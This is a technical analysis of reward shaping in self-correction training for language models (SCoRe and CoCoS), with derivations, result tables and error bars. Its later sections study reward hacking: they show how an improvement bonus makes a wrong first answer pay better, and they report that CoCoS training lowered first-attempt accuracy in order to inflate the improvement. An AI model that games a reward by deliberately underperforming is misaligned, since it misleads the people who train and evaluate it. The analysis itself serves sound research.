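Multiplying the second attempt's reward by 11 still matters because it increases that reward's weight relative to the first attempt's reward, which keeps its weight of 1 and trains the same parameters. It also increases the reward's weight relative to the KL penalty on the second attempt, as if the penalty's coefficient had fallen from 0.01 to about 0.0009. Because SCoRe's optimizer, Adam, adjusts its steps to the recent size of the gradients, the factor of 11 mainly changes how much each part of the objective contributes to a step and probably doesn't make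 the steps 11 times larger.

The bonus can't make a harmful revision profitable. Here is what copying and revising would earn at untrained Gemini's repair and spoil rates, where "revising" means responding to the instruction as the untrained model does:

| First answer | Copying, no bonus | Revising, no bonus | Gain from revising, no bonus | Copying, bonus | Revising, bonus | Gain from revising, bonus |
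|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 0.70 | −0.30 | 1 | −2.30 | −3.30 |
| Wrong | 0 | 0.10 | +0.10 | 0 | 1.07 | +1.07 |
| Average over all problems | 0.53 | 0.41 | −0.11 | 0.53 | −0.71 | −1.23 |

The bonus multiplies every gain or loss from revising by 11. More generally, the average gain over copying is (1 + α)Δ, with Δ written as a fraction, so a positive α can't change the sign of the average gain. With or without the bonus, leaving a right answer alone is worth about three times as much as trying to repair a wrong one.

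This suggests a reason for running Stage I first. The bonus would strengthen the incentive to copy relative to the KL penalty if Stage II started from untrained Gemini, but it strengthens the incentive to revise if Stage I has already made Δ positive. The early incentive can't fully explain the outcome, because a run without Stage I still ended with a Δ of +2.2 points, half of full SCoRe's +4.4. The calculation applies only to the repair and spoil rates at the start, and these change during training.

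### A related result on rewarding progress

*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024), which shares two authors with SCoRe, makes a closely related point about a different kind of bonus, one that rewards the individual steps of a single solution. It measures a step's progress by how much the step changes the probability of reaching the right final answer. This change is the step's advantage, A = Q − V, where Q is the probability of success after the step and V is the probability before it.

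If the probabilities are those of the model in training, adding αA to the usual reward signal gives

Q + αA = (1 + α)Q − αV

V depends only on what came before the step, so it acts as a baseline, just as r1 does in SCoRe. Setlur and colleagues conclude that such a bonus produces the same policy gradient update as rewarding the final answer alone, though strictly the update is scaled by 1 + α. They avoid this by measuring progress with a different model, which they call a prover. A step can then receive credit for making the problem easier for the prover, even if the model in training would still fail from there.

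Their results with provers therefore don't show that SCoRe's bonus works the same way. SCoRe measures progress by comparing the correctness of the model's own two answers, without a second model. In both cases, subtracting a value that was fixed before the model acted does not change the direction of the expected update.

### Where the derivation could fail

The argument assumes that the current model writes the second attempts. This still holds if the first answers are stored ones from the base model, because the current model writes the second attempts after r1 is fixed. Training on stored second attempts would violate the assumption, since the average of ∇ log π(y2|s) over another model's answers need not be zero.

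The argument also assumes that the algorithm doesn't normalize advantages (rewards after subtracting a baseline). Some methods, including GRPO, divide them by their standard deviation within a group of samples. If a group contained only second attempts after the same first attempt, normalization would remove both the factor of 11 and the −10r1, and the bonus would have almost no effect except through any separate KL penalty. If the group mixed right and wrong first attempts, the standard deviation would depend on both answers, and the terms would not cancel as simply. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) works through a similar case for models that search for information. When all the final answers in a group earn the same reward, lowering the coefficient of a retrieval bonus hardly reduces the standardized update.

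SCoRe's own algorithm subtracts the average reward of other samples and doesn't need this division. A later re-implementation in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (Abbasloo and Cheng, 2026) also comes close to meeting the assumptions. It keeps α = 10, the KL penalties of 0.1 and 0.01, and per-turn credit, and it compares each sample with seven others for the same problem. But its clipped update limits how far one batch can push a probability. That limit depends on the advantage's sign, which subtracting 10r1 can change, so the cancellation is only approximate in this version.

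Even when the cancellation is exact, it holds only on average. In a single batch, the −10r1 term changes how much each sampled answer counts. A good baseline makes learning less noisy, which is why *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) subtracts the average reward in its version of Setlur's method.

For untrained Gemini, the number that multiplies each update has an estimated variance of about 21 with SCoRe's shaped reward and 29 with a reward of 11r2, after subtracting the overall average from each reward. The difference grows as answers flip less often, because SCoRe then gives most second attempts a reward of 0 or 1, while the alternative gives them 0 or 11. This fits Kumar and colleagues' description of a bonus that emphasizes flips, but the benefit would come from less noisy updates, not from a stronger preference for revision.

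A baseline may also affect how much the model improves with each update. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) analyzes simple problems with a fixed set of actions and finds that progress from one sampled update is not proportional to the reward minus the baseline. Two rewards with the same expected gradient can therefore lead to different results after many finite steps.

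Choosing which checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's weights) to keep could bring back the penalty on first-attempt accuracy that per-turn credit removes. Kumar and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the highest training reward but did not specify whether that reward included the bonus. If it did, and they added up both attempts, the score would be 11r2 − 9r1. A checkpoint that went from 50% to 58% would score 1.88, while one that went from 60% to 64% would score only 1.64 despite being more accurate on both attempts. Selecting by r1 + r2 would avoid this.

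### The missing control

One further run could test the derivation directly by rewarding the second attempt in Stage II with 11r2, without the difference term, and keeping Stage I and every other setting the same. Kumar and colleagues report no such run. Removing the bonus in their ablation lowered Δ from 4.4 to 2.6 points, but also reduced the weight on r2 from 11 to 1. The ablation therefore can't separate the effect of rewarding improvement from that of giving the second attempt more weight.

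If the control matched SCoRe over several runs, the extra weight would be enough to explain the bonus's effect. If SCoRe did better, the next step would be to give the control a less noisy baseline by sampling several second attempts after each first attempt and subtracting their average reward. If that removed SCoRe's advantage, noise would be the likely explanation. Otherwise, the derivation would be missing something about how the bonus affects training.

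## What SCoRe's gains consist of

Kumar and colleagues report that SCoRe raised Δ above the base model's by 15.6 points in mathematics and 9.1 points in code. Most of the gain in mathematics came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, while most of the gain in code came from correcting more wrong answers.

The SCoRe experiments tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on 500 MATH problems kept out of training, and Gemini 1.0 Pro on HumanEval's 164 Python problems. Both models used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, and made two attempts at each problem. The paper reports one result for each method, without error bars or repeated training runs.

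### Mathematics: fewer spoiled answers

The table compares SCoRe with the fine-tuned models discussed earlier and with Self-Refine, a 2023 prompting method in which a model comments on its own answer and then rewrites it. The STaR row is for the version with right-to-right pairs. The last two columns can be calculated from the others.

| Method | First attempt | Second attempt | Δ (points) | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Repair rate | Spoil rate |
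|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 52.6% | 41.4% | −11.2 | 4.6% | 15.8% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| Self-Refine | 52.8% | 51.8% | −1.0 | 3.2% | 4.2% | 6.8% | 8.0% |
| STaR | 53.6% | 54.0% | +0.4 | 2.6% | 2.2% | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | +1.8 | 5.4% | 3.6% | 11.3% | 6.9% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 | 5.8% | 1.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |

Of the 15.6 points, 14.4 came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and 1.2 from correcting more wrong ones. These gains correspond to 72 and 6 problems, respectively.

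This split slightly understates SCoRe's improvement in repairing answers, because its better first attempts left only 200 wrong answers to repair, against 237 for the base model. The share repaired rose from 9.7% to 14.5%. Applying the base model's repair and spoiling rates to SCoRe's first attempts adjusts for the different starting points. At those rates, about 19 answers would have been repaired and 90 spoiled, whereas SCoRe repaired 29 and spoiled 7. By this count, training raised Δ by 18.5 points, but repairs still account for only 1.9 of them.

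Leaving right answers alone helps a user who asks for a second look. But copying every first answer would have recovered 11.2 points, and Self-Refine recovered 10.2 with prompting alone. The 4.4 points by which SCoRe beats copying are a better measure of what its revisions add than the total gain of 15.6.

Second-attempt accuracy rose by 23.0 points, from 41.4% to 64.4%. Of those points, 11.2 come from no longer losing accuracy at the second attempt, 7.4 from better first attempts, and 4.4 from the net gain through revision.

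Pair-SFT corrected 27 wrong answers and SCoRe corrected 29, although Pair-SFT had more wrong answers to correct. Pair-SFT also changed 18 right answers to wrong ones, compared with 7 for SCoRe. SCoRe's final accuracy was 10.2 points higher than Pair-SFT's, mainly because its first attempts were 7.6 points more accurate.

### What the repairs look like

Some of the published examples show the model fixing a specific mistake. In one, the task is to divide 18 student representatives between two grades with 520 and 650 students. In its first attempt, the model confused one grade's share of all students with the ratio between the grades, got 12.47 representatives for the larger grade and rounded up to 13. In its second attempt, it used the right ratio, 4 to 5, and got 10.

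Another example counts as a repair although its reasoning is wrong. The problem asks for the smallest possible size of one coefficient in a polynomial whose roots are distinct integers. The roots must multiply to 33 or −33. In its second attempt, the model compared three sets of roots and gave the right answer, 14, but two of the sets multiply to −99 and −3,465. The checker grades only the final answer, so it scores this case the same as a sound correction.

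Kumar and colleagues observe that the model was especially good at fixing calculation errors and tended to write out more steps on its second attempt. It sometimes rewrote the whole solution and sometimes kept the correct parts. They don't count how often each happened, so we can't tell from the examples how many of the 29 repairs began with the model finding its mistake. Writing out more steps would also help a model that simply solved the problem again.

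On the two easiest of MATH's five difficulty levels, the model changed no correct answers to wrong ones. Its net gain was similar across the other three levels.

### Code: more repairs

The results on HumanEval look quite different. The last column gives results on MBPP-R, the test described earlier in which the models repair faulty programs written by PaLM 2.

| Method | First attempt | Second attempt | Δ (points) | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | PaLM 2 programs repaired |
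|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 53.7% | 56.7% | +3.0 | 7.9% | 4.9% | 47.3% |
| Self-Refine | 53.7% | 52.5% | −1.2 | 9.8% | 11.0% | 30.7% |
| Pair-SFT | 56.1% | 54.3% | −1.8 | 4.3% | 6.1% | 59.8% |
| SCoRe | 52.4% | 64.6% | +12.2 | 15.2% | 3.0% | 60.6% |

SCoRe repaired 25 programs and spoiled 5, while the base model repaired 13 and spoiled 8. The net gain therefore grew by 15 problems, 12 of which came from additional repairs. The repair rate rose from 17.1% to 32.1%, and the number of wrong first attempts hardly changed, so a shift in starting accuracy can't explain the increase.

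First-attempt accuracy fell from 53.7% to 52.4%, which raises Δ even if revision doesn't improve. The fall is only two problems, too few to establish that training made first answers worse. But first attempts didn't improve here, although they did in mathematics. The 15-problem rise in Δ consists of 13 more right answers at the second attempt and 2 fewer at the first.

The comparison with Pair-SFT is the best evidence in the paper for training a model on its own current mistakes. Models trained with the two methods were almost equally good at repairing PaLM 2's programs. When they corrected their own programs, the SCoRe model gained 12.2 points and the Pair-SFT model lost 1.8.

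Kumar and colleagues don't explain why code produced so many more repairs than mathematics. One possible reason is that the base model already gained 3.0 points from revising code, so copying would have lowered its score, unlike in mathematics.

Code may also be easier to check. HumanEval hides its tests from the model, but its problem statements often include sample inputs and outputs. The paper shows two HumanEval repairs, and in both the first program fails on a sample in the problem statement. One program, which should count even and odd digits, crashes on the sample input −12 because it tries to read the minus sign as a digit. A model could find such an error without outside feedback by working through the sample, but two chosen examples don't show that the model did this regularly.

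### How much could be chance

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a test's questions as a random sample from a much larger set. A score then has a standard error, which measures how much it would typically vary from one sample of questions to another. To compare two sets of answers to the same questions, he computes the standard error of the difference in scores from the differences on each question.

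The method works equally well for two attempts by one model. Each problem counts +1 if the model repaired its answer, −1 if it spoiled it, and 0 otherwise. The standard error of Δ is then

√( (share repaired + share spoiled − Δ²) / n )

where n is the number of problems. For SCoRe on MATH this is √( (0.058 + 0.014 − 0.044²) / 500 ), or about 1.2 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so the gain is 4.4 ± 2.3 points, or roughly 2 to 7. Chance is an unlikely explanation for it. If repairs and spoiled answers were equally likely, 36 changes would split 29 to 7 or more unevenly only about three times in 10,000. On HumanEval the gain is 12.2 ± 6.3 points.

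Greedy decoding doesn't narrow these intervals. It gives the same answers every time, at least in principle, but the 500 test problems are still only a sample of those that could have been used. Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature (the setting that controls randomness, which is zero in greedy decoding) just to reduce noise. In one of his examples, doing so triples the variance that comes from the choice of questions.

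The intervals also leave out variation between training runs. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared models that differed only in their random training seed. On one benchmark, more pairs differed significantly than chance would predict, and on another, fewer did. A second SCoRe run could therefore differ from the first by more than the choice of questions would explain.

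Repeated evaluations have undermined some other results in mathematical reasoning. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine models with 20 random seeds each, and scores on the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 competition varied by up to 15 points. The gains of several small models trained by reinforcement learning fell within the variation in their starting model's scores. SCoRe's mathematics test is much larger, and greedy decoding has no sampling seed, so a swing of that size is unlikely here. But without repeated training runs, the stability of SCoRe's 4.4-point gain is unknown.

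### Which parts of the method matter

Kumar and colleagues also trained five variants of SCoRe on MATH, each with one component removed or replaced. The last column shows by how many problems each variant's net gain fell short of the full method's.

| Variant | First attempt | Second attempt | Δ (points) | Shortfall in net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 | |
| Trained on single attempts only | 61.8% | 59.4% | −2.4 | 34 problems |
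| No Stage I | 59.2% | 61.4% | +2.2 | 11 problems |
| No progress bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% | +2.6 | 9 problems |
| STaR in place of REINFORCE in Stage II | 56.2% | 58.4% | +2.2 | 11 problems |
| No online first attempts | 60.4% | 60.6% | +0.2 | 21 problems |

The paper doesn't report how many answers each variant repaired and spoiled, so exact margins of error can't be calculated. If each variant changed the correctness of 36 answers, as full SCoRe did, and the changes in the two models being compared were unrelated, the difference between their values of Δ would have a 95% margin of error of about 3.3 points, or 16 problems. The shortfalls of 9 and 11 problems are within that margin. The margin would be narrower if the two models tended to repair the same problems.

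Final accuracy doesn't settle the matter either. Wang found that on many benchmarks the standard error of the difference between two models is about as large as that of one model's score. For a score of 64.4% on 500 problems, that standard error is 2.1 points, so a difference needs to reach about 4.2 points, or 21 problems, to be significant at the 5% level. Removing Stage I reduced the number of correct answers by 15 and removing the bonus reduced it by 9, so neither drop reaches that threshold.

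The evidence that Stage I and the bonus each improve the final model is therefore weak, although both results are in the direction Kumar and colleagues expected. The training curves give Stage I some further support, because they show that it kept the model changing its answers. The bonus has less support, and the run without it also gave the second attempt less weight, so that run doesn't isolate the bonus's effect. The table has no run without both components, so it can't show whether one makes the other unnecessary.

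The larger shortfalls are more convincing. The variant without online first attempts gained only 0.2 points. Kumar and colleagues don't describe this run, but its name suggests that the model practiced only on stored first attempts from the base model. If so, the result agrees with that of Pair-SFT, which learned to correct old mistakes but not its own.

Training on single attempts produced the highest first-attempt accuracy, 61.8%, but accuracy fell by 2.4 points at the second attempt. That drop is 8.8 points smaller than the base model's. A model with no training in revision therefore achieved more than half of SCoRe's 15.6-point improvement in Δ.

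Comparing SCoRe with this variant also gives the fairest estimate of what SCoRe offers in practice. Someone using the single-attempt model could stop at its first answer, which is right 61.8% of the time. SCoRe's second attempt is right 64.4% of the time, a gain of 13 problems, but it requires generating two solutions. By Wang's rule, that difference could be due to chance.

Kumar and colleagues tried one change to how rewards pass between attempts. They set the discount factor γ to 0.8 instead of 0 and used a bonus multiplier of 1. The model collapsed as it had under plain reinforcement learning. With these settings the first attempt's return works out at

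r1 + 0.8 × (r2 + (r2 − r1)) = 0.2 r1 + 1.6 r2

A right first answer is still worth slightly more than a wrong one, so this reward doesn't favor deliberate mistakes. But the multiplier was a tenth of SCoRe's, so the run doesn't isolate the effect of γ.

### A smaller model with three attempts

The 2025 conference version of the SCoRe paper adds results for Gemma 2, a small model trained on three attempts per problem. For this model, Stage I had two parts, the first training the second attempt and the next training the third.

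| Gemma 2 on MATH | First attempt | Second attempt | Third attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 16.8% | 16.8% | 17.0% |
| After Stage I, first part | 17.6% | 20.0% | 19.8% |
| After Stage I, second part | 16.6% | 18.4% | 23.2% |
| After Stage II | 23.0% | 24.0% | 24.0% |

At the end of Stage I, third attempts scored 6.6 points higher than first attempts. Stage II then let the first attempt improve, and it rose to 23.0%, almost the level the third attempt had already reached. The third attempt rose by only 0.8 points. Most of the Stage I gap had therefore come from holding the first attempt back. In the finished model, revision added one point at the second attempt and nothing at the third.

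Kumar and colleagues call the boost to Gemma's self-correction significant, a description that better fits the final model's results on two other tests. On Functional MATH, which varies the details of MATH problems, accuracy rose from 23.4% at the first attempt to 25.6% at the third. On MathOdyssey, a much harder collection, it rose from 3.9% to 5.7%.

Stage I's penalty kept first-attempt accuracy close to the base model's on MATH, but it fell from 21.4% to 17.7% on Functional MATH and from 4.1% to 2.3% on MathOdyssey. The third attempt on MathOdyssey reached 4.1%, so the 1.8-point gain over the first attempt only recovered the accuracy lost in Stage I. Stage II brought first-attempt accuracy back up on both tests.

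### Revising compared with sampling more answers

A second attempt takes about as much computation as another independent answer, so Kumar and colleagues compared the two. They sampled solutions at a temperature of 0.7 and took the most common final answer. With 32 samples per problem, generating 32 independent solutions raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while generating 16 solutions and revising each one once raised it by 10.5 points.

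The 3.1-point advantage is encouraging, since Huang and colleagues had found that voting among independently sampled answers beat prompting a model to revise its answers. But the advantage amounts to about 16 problems, and the paper gives no margin of error. SCoRe also trains the model to do better on its second attempt than on its first, so voting among revised solutions starts from better individual answers, whether or not the model found errors in the originals.

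A stronger baseline would be the model trained on single attempts, whose first answers were better than SCoRe's. Kumar and colleagues don't report how it performs with 32 votes. If SCoRe with revision still did better, that would show revising is the better use of computation even when compared with a model trained to answer once.

### Ten attempts

Kumar and colleagues also had the models keep revising for ten attempts. SCoRe's accuracy rose slightly after the second attempt and then leveled off, while Pair-SFT's did not improve after the second.

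SCoRe's progress stopped early, well below the break-even point. With a repair rate of 14.5% and a spoil rate of 2.3%, the identity from the first section puts that point at about 86% accuracy. If both rates had stayed constant, accuracy would have reached 68% at the third attempt and 81% at the tenth. The published plot's scale ends at around 65%, so the rates must have changed almost immediately.

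Kumar and colleagues suggest that repeated revision quickly produces responses unlike those the model saw in training, which covered only two attempts. Alternatively, the first revision may fix the errors the model is able to correct, leaving mostly problems it can't solve. Training on more attempts should improve later revisions more under the first explanation than under the second. Gemma's third attempt added nothing on MATH even though training had included it. This slightly favors the second explanation, but Gemma is a much weaker model, and its second attempt had added only one point.

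## CoCoS: when a bonus for improvement pays for a worse first answer

SCoRe's bonus for improvement doesn't affect the reward for the first attempt, because Kumar and colleagues use per-turn credit. With cross-turn credit and a large bonus, a wrong first answer can earn more reward than a right one. Cho and colleagues ran into this problem while developing CoCoS, a method for small models that write code. They kept cross-turn credit but chose a reward that penalizes a right first answer less.

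### How the bonus reaches the first attempt

With SCoRe's bonus, the second attempt earns r2 + α(r2 − r1). If a discount factor γ passes this reward back, the first attempt's return is

G1 = r1 + γ × (r2 + α(r2 − r1)) = (1 − γα) r1 + γ(1 + α) r2

The coefficient of r1 is negative whenever γα is greater than 1, which at SCoRe's α = 10 means any γ above 0.1. With γ = 1, the return is −9r1 + 11r2, so a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 11, while two right answers earn 2.

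A negative coefficient doesn't always make a wrong first answer the better one, because a right first answer also makes a right second answer more likely. Let the keep rate be the share of right first answers that are still right after the second attempt, which is one minus the spoil rate. On average, being right at first earns more if

1 − γα + γ(1 + α) × (keep rate − repair rate) > 0

A model that always copies its first answer has a keep rate of 1 and a repair rate of 0. The left side is then 1 + γ, so a right first answer always brings more reward than a wrong one. This incentive can reverse once the model begins to revise. The table shows the reward that first attempts would have received with α = 10 and γ = 1, at the repair and spoil rates of the Gemini models before and after SCoRe.

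| Model | Keep rate | Repair rate | Average return, right first answer | Average return, wrong first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, untrained | 70.0% | 9.7% | −1.30 | 1.07 |
| Mathematics, after SCoRe | 97.7% | 14.5% | 1.74 | 1.60 |
| Code, untrained | 90.9% | 17.1% | 1.00 | 1.88 |
| Code, after SCoRe | 94.2% | 32.1% | 1.36 | 3.53 |

A wrong first answer would have earned more reward than a correct one in three of the four cases. For the code model, the gap is wider after training than before, because a model that repairs more of its errors gets the bonus more often. If episodes with wrong first answers earn more reward on average, the algorithm makes those answers more likely, even if the model has no plan to exploit the bonus.

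### The terms missing from the bonus

Reinforcement-learning researchers have long known that reward shaping, which adds extra rewards to guide training, can backfire. Klassen (2016), in the slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes an experiment from 1998 in which a simulated cyclist earned reward for riding towards a goal but lost nothing for riding away from it. The cyclist learned to ride in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

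Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. It gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following reward to each move from a state s to a state s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Riding away from the goal now loses as much reward as riding back gains. Over a whole episode, each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so after discounting they all cancel, and only the potentials of the starting and final states remain. If the final potential is zero, every strategy's total reward changes by the same amount, so the best strategy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the problem, any other kind of added reward can change the best strategy in some cases.

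The guarantee in *Policy Invariance* covers tasks that never end or that end in a state with zero potential. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that the guarantee fails if training cuts episodes short in states with other potentials. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the general requirement that whatever remains at the end must not depend on the actions taken.

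In two-attempt training, a natural potential is zero before the first attempt, αr1 after it, and zero at the end. The table compares the resulting rewards with SCoRe's bonus.

| | Added to the first attempt's reward | Added to the second attempt's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Potential-based shaping | γαr1 | −αr1 |
| SCoRe's bonus | nothing | αr2 − αr1 |

With potential-based shaping, the first attempt's return is

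r1 + γαr1 + γ(r2 − αr1) = r1 + γr2

which is exactly the return without any shaping. SCoRe's bonus leaves out the term γαr1, which would pay the model in advance for a right first answer and so offset the later deduction. It also adds αr2 at the end, where a potential-based reward would add nothing. The missing term is what creates the penalty on a right first answer. If a designer restored it and kept αr2, the return would be r1 + γ(1 + α)r2, which favors the second attempt but never counts a right first answer against the model.

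Suppose that a model knows the answer to a problem and can give it at either attempt. Without a bonus, being right twice earns 2 and going from wrong to right earns 1. Potential-based shaping at γ = 1 leaves both totals unchanged. With SCoRe's bonus passed back in full, being right twice still earns 2 but going from wrong to right earns 11, so the best strategy is to give a wrong answer and then correct it. Unlike the cyclist, the model can collect its bonus only once per episode, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that even a one-time bonus can change which sequences of actions earn the most.

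A designer who wants to prevent behavior collapse may not want the guarantee anyway. Kumar and colleagues added the bonus to break the tie between getting the answer right on the first attempt and correcting it later. Potential-based shaping can speed up learning, but it would preserve that tie, so it couldn't make correction the better strategy.

SCoRe avoids the penalty by setting γ to 0. This also makes the missing term γαr1 zero, and the −αr1 in the second attempt's reward acts only as a baseline, as derived earlier.

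### SCoRe's own trial of cross-turn credit

In the trial by Kumar and colleagues that collapsed with γ = 0.8 and α = 1, the first attempt's return was 0.2r1 + 1.6r2. At untrained Gemini's rates, a correct first answer would have earned 1.32 on average and a wrong one 0.16, so the reward encouraged correct first answers, just as plain reinforcement learning does. The bonus also doubled the weight on a correct second answer. Neither change added an incentive to revise, so one would expect the collapse from the formula.

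The paper presents this run as a variation on standard two-attempt training, apparently without the Stage I constraint, so it doesn't show whether cross-turn credit would also cause collapse after Stage I. It also doesn't test the dangerous combination of cross-turn credit and a large improvement bonus. With γ = 0.8 and α = 10, the return would have been −7r1 + 8.8r2, and at the same rates a right first answer would have earned −0.84 and a wrong one 0.85. CoCoS provides the evidence that such a reward makes first answers worse.

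### Why SCoRe's first-attempt penalty failed on small models

Cho and colleagues trained three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B. They first tried SCoRe's Stage I on Qwen, using Python problems from MBPP. The KL divergence for first attempts grew rapidly despite the penalty meant to keep it small, and the reward fell to zero.

The CoCoS paper attributes the failure to first and second attempts that were almost the same. In 93% of the cases where Qwen's second attempt was wrong, the model had changed almost nothing (an edit distance ratio of at most 0.05), compared with 32% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Llama made no edits in 99% of such cases. Because the same weights produce both attempts, an update that changes the second attempt will also change a nearly identical first one. The reward for r2 and the penalty on first attempts then work against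 each other.

Qwen may have left its programs unchanged because it often mistakes incorrect programs for correct ones. In a related test, Cho and colleagues asked it to judge whether programs were correct. It accepted about 89% of them, although only 39% passed their tests.

Two further runs support the explanation. Training no longer collapsed when Cho and colleagues removed the extra penalty. It also stayed stable with the penalty at SCoRe's value of 0.25 when they first fine-tuned Qwen to give two different answers, using its own programs as first attempts and Gemini's as second attempts. But they deliberately overfitted this version to MBPP, so it may have been stable because it earned rewards more often rather than because its attempts differed.

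Near-identical attempts also can't fully explain the collapse. If the penalty had only kept both attempts from changing, the KL measure should have stayed low. Its rapid growth suggests that the optimization became unstable. Llama eventually collapsed even without the penalty, which Cho and colleagues attribute to a pass-or-fail reward that gave a weak model too little to learn from.

### The CoCoS reward

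CoCoS drops the extra first-attempt penalty, keeps the general KL penalty at 0.01, and reinforces both attempts with a single reward for the whole episode:

R = γr1 + (r2 − r1) = r2 − (1 − γ)r1

Here γ weights the first attempt's score, not later rewards as a discount would. If r2 − r1 were the whole reward, a model could raise it by lowering r1. The term γr1 restores part of the reward the model loses when its first answer is right.

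Up to a constant factor, this is SCoRe's shaped reward with full cross-turn credit. At a discount factor of 1, SCoRe's return is (1 − α)r1 + (1 + α)r2. Dividing by 1 + α gives the CoCoS reward with

CoCoS's γ = 2 ÷ (1 + α)

Cho and colleagues tried four values. For each, the table gives the corresponding SCoRe bonus multiplier, the reward for each kind of episode when answers score 1 or 0, and the result they report. An episode with two wrong answers always earns 0.

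| CoCoS's γ | Equivalent α | Right, then right | Right, then wrong | Wrong, then right | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Infinite | 0 | −1 | 1 | First attempts got worse |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | Stable, used in the main runs |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Attempts became tightly coupled, no self-correction |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Unstable training |

SCoRe's α = 10 corresponds to a γ of about 0.18, close to γ = 0, the setting that made first attempts worse. At γ = 0, a right first answer can never get a higher average reward than a wrong one. The two tie only if the model never corrects a wrong answer and never changes a right answer to a wrong one. Cho and colleagues report that training at this setting often raised the difference r2 − r1 by lowering r1. Microsoft Research later retrained SCoRe and reported another exploit of a reward for improvement.

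At γ = 1, the reward is r2 alone, and the result matches the collapse that Kumar and colleagues saw when they rewarded only second attempts. At γ = 2, the reward is r1 + r2. Cho and colleagues attribute the instability at this setting to the difficulty of telling which attempt earned the reward. But CoCoS gives both attempts the same score at every setting, so that difficulty doesn't explain why training was stable at γ = 0.5.

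For second attempts, −(1 − γ)r1 is again only a baseline, so the expected update is the same at all four settings of γ. Lowering γ directly affects first attempts, which earn less reward for being correct. One can infer from the reward, though the CoCoS paper does not claim it, that the method encourages revision by slowing the improvement of first attempts. This leaves the model with more of its own mistakes to practice on, much as SCoRe's Stage I does.

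### When being right first stops paying

At γ = 0.5, an episode that goes from wrong to right earns 1 and one that is right throughout earns 0.5. Whether this encourages wrong first answers depends on how often they lead to right second ones. After training with CoCoS, Qwen kept 96% of its right answers on the 500 MBPP test problems and repaired 20% of its wrong ones. With pass-or-fail rewards, the averages are

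Right first answer: 0.96 × 0.5 + 0.04 × (−0.5) = 0.46

Wrong first answer: 0.20 × 1 = 0.20

Being right at first therefore still pays, though the advantage of 0.26 is only about a third of the 0.76 it would be at γ = 1. In general, a right first answer earns more only if

keep rate − repair rate > 1 − γ

With a keep rate of 96% and γ = 0.5, the advantage disappears once the model repairs more than 46% of its mistakes. A method that taught self-correction very well would thus start to reward first attempts for being wrong. Raising γ to 0.8 would move the threshold to 76%, but it would also bring the reward closer to r2 alone, which led to collapse.

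The average repair rate probably makes the reward look safer than it is. CoCoS samples two episodes for each problem and compares their rewards, so the incentive for the first attempt depends on the repair rate for that problem. The 20% average includes problems that the model can't solve, where both first attempts are wrong and there is no right answer to discourage. On a problem that the model usually solves when it starts afresh, it might repair 70% of its wrong answers. A wrong first answer would then earn 0.70, compared with 0.46 for a right one. Cho and colleagues don't report repair rates for individual problems, so it is unclear how often this happened.

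The actual CoCoS reward also gives partial credit. It sets r1 and r2 to the share of a problem's tests that each program passes, so a second program that passes one more test earns a little more even if it still fails others. This gives weak models more to learn from, but it makes some comparisons between episodes odd. Take a problem with three tests:

| Tests passed, first program | Tests passed, second program | CoCoS reward |
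|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0.50 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0.33 |
| 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0.50 |
| 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0.67 |

A fully correct program followed by another fully correct one receives less reward than a useless program followed by one that still fails a test. For any given first program, the reward is always higher when the second program passes more tests, so the problem again lies with first attempts.

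In a run with pass-or-fail rewards, Qwen's accuracy on MBPP rose from 45.0% on the first attempt to 51.2% on the second. With partial credit, it rose from 45.0% to 54.2%. The difference in second-attempt accuracy amounts to 15 problems, which chance could explain. On HumanEval, both versions gained 3.0 points, though partial credit produced more accurate first and second attempts.

### What CoCoS changed

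Before reinforcement learning, Cho and colleagues fine-tuned each model on KodCode, a separate set of coding problems, so that it would produce programs they could run. They tested the fine-tuned models without examples in the prompt, and the scores were much lower than those of the original models, which had been given three examples. The original Qwen model scored 43.8%, compared with 9.0% for the fine-tuned version.

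The table shows results on MBPP. Turn-RL, a comparison method, uses the same reward as CoCoS but trains the model only on second attempts, which follow a fixed set of stored first attempts.

| Model | Version | First attempt | Second attempt | Δ (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Original, three examples | 43.8% | 44.6% | +0.8 |
| Qwen | Starting model | 9.0% | 10.2% | +1.2 |
| Qwen | Turn-RL | 46.4% | 48.6% | +2.2 |
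| Qwen | CoCoS | 45.0% | 54.2% | +9.2 |
| Llama | Original, three examples | 27.6% | 27.6% | 0.0 |
| Llama | Starting model | 10.4% | 11.0% | +0.6 |
| Llama | Turn-RL | 16.6% | 16.4% | −0.2 |
| Llama | CoCoS | 57.2% | 59.4% | +2.2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | Original, three examples | 46.4% | 46.0% | −0.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | Starting model | 16.6% | 20.2% | +3.6 |
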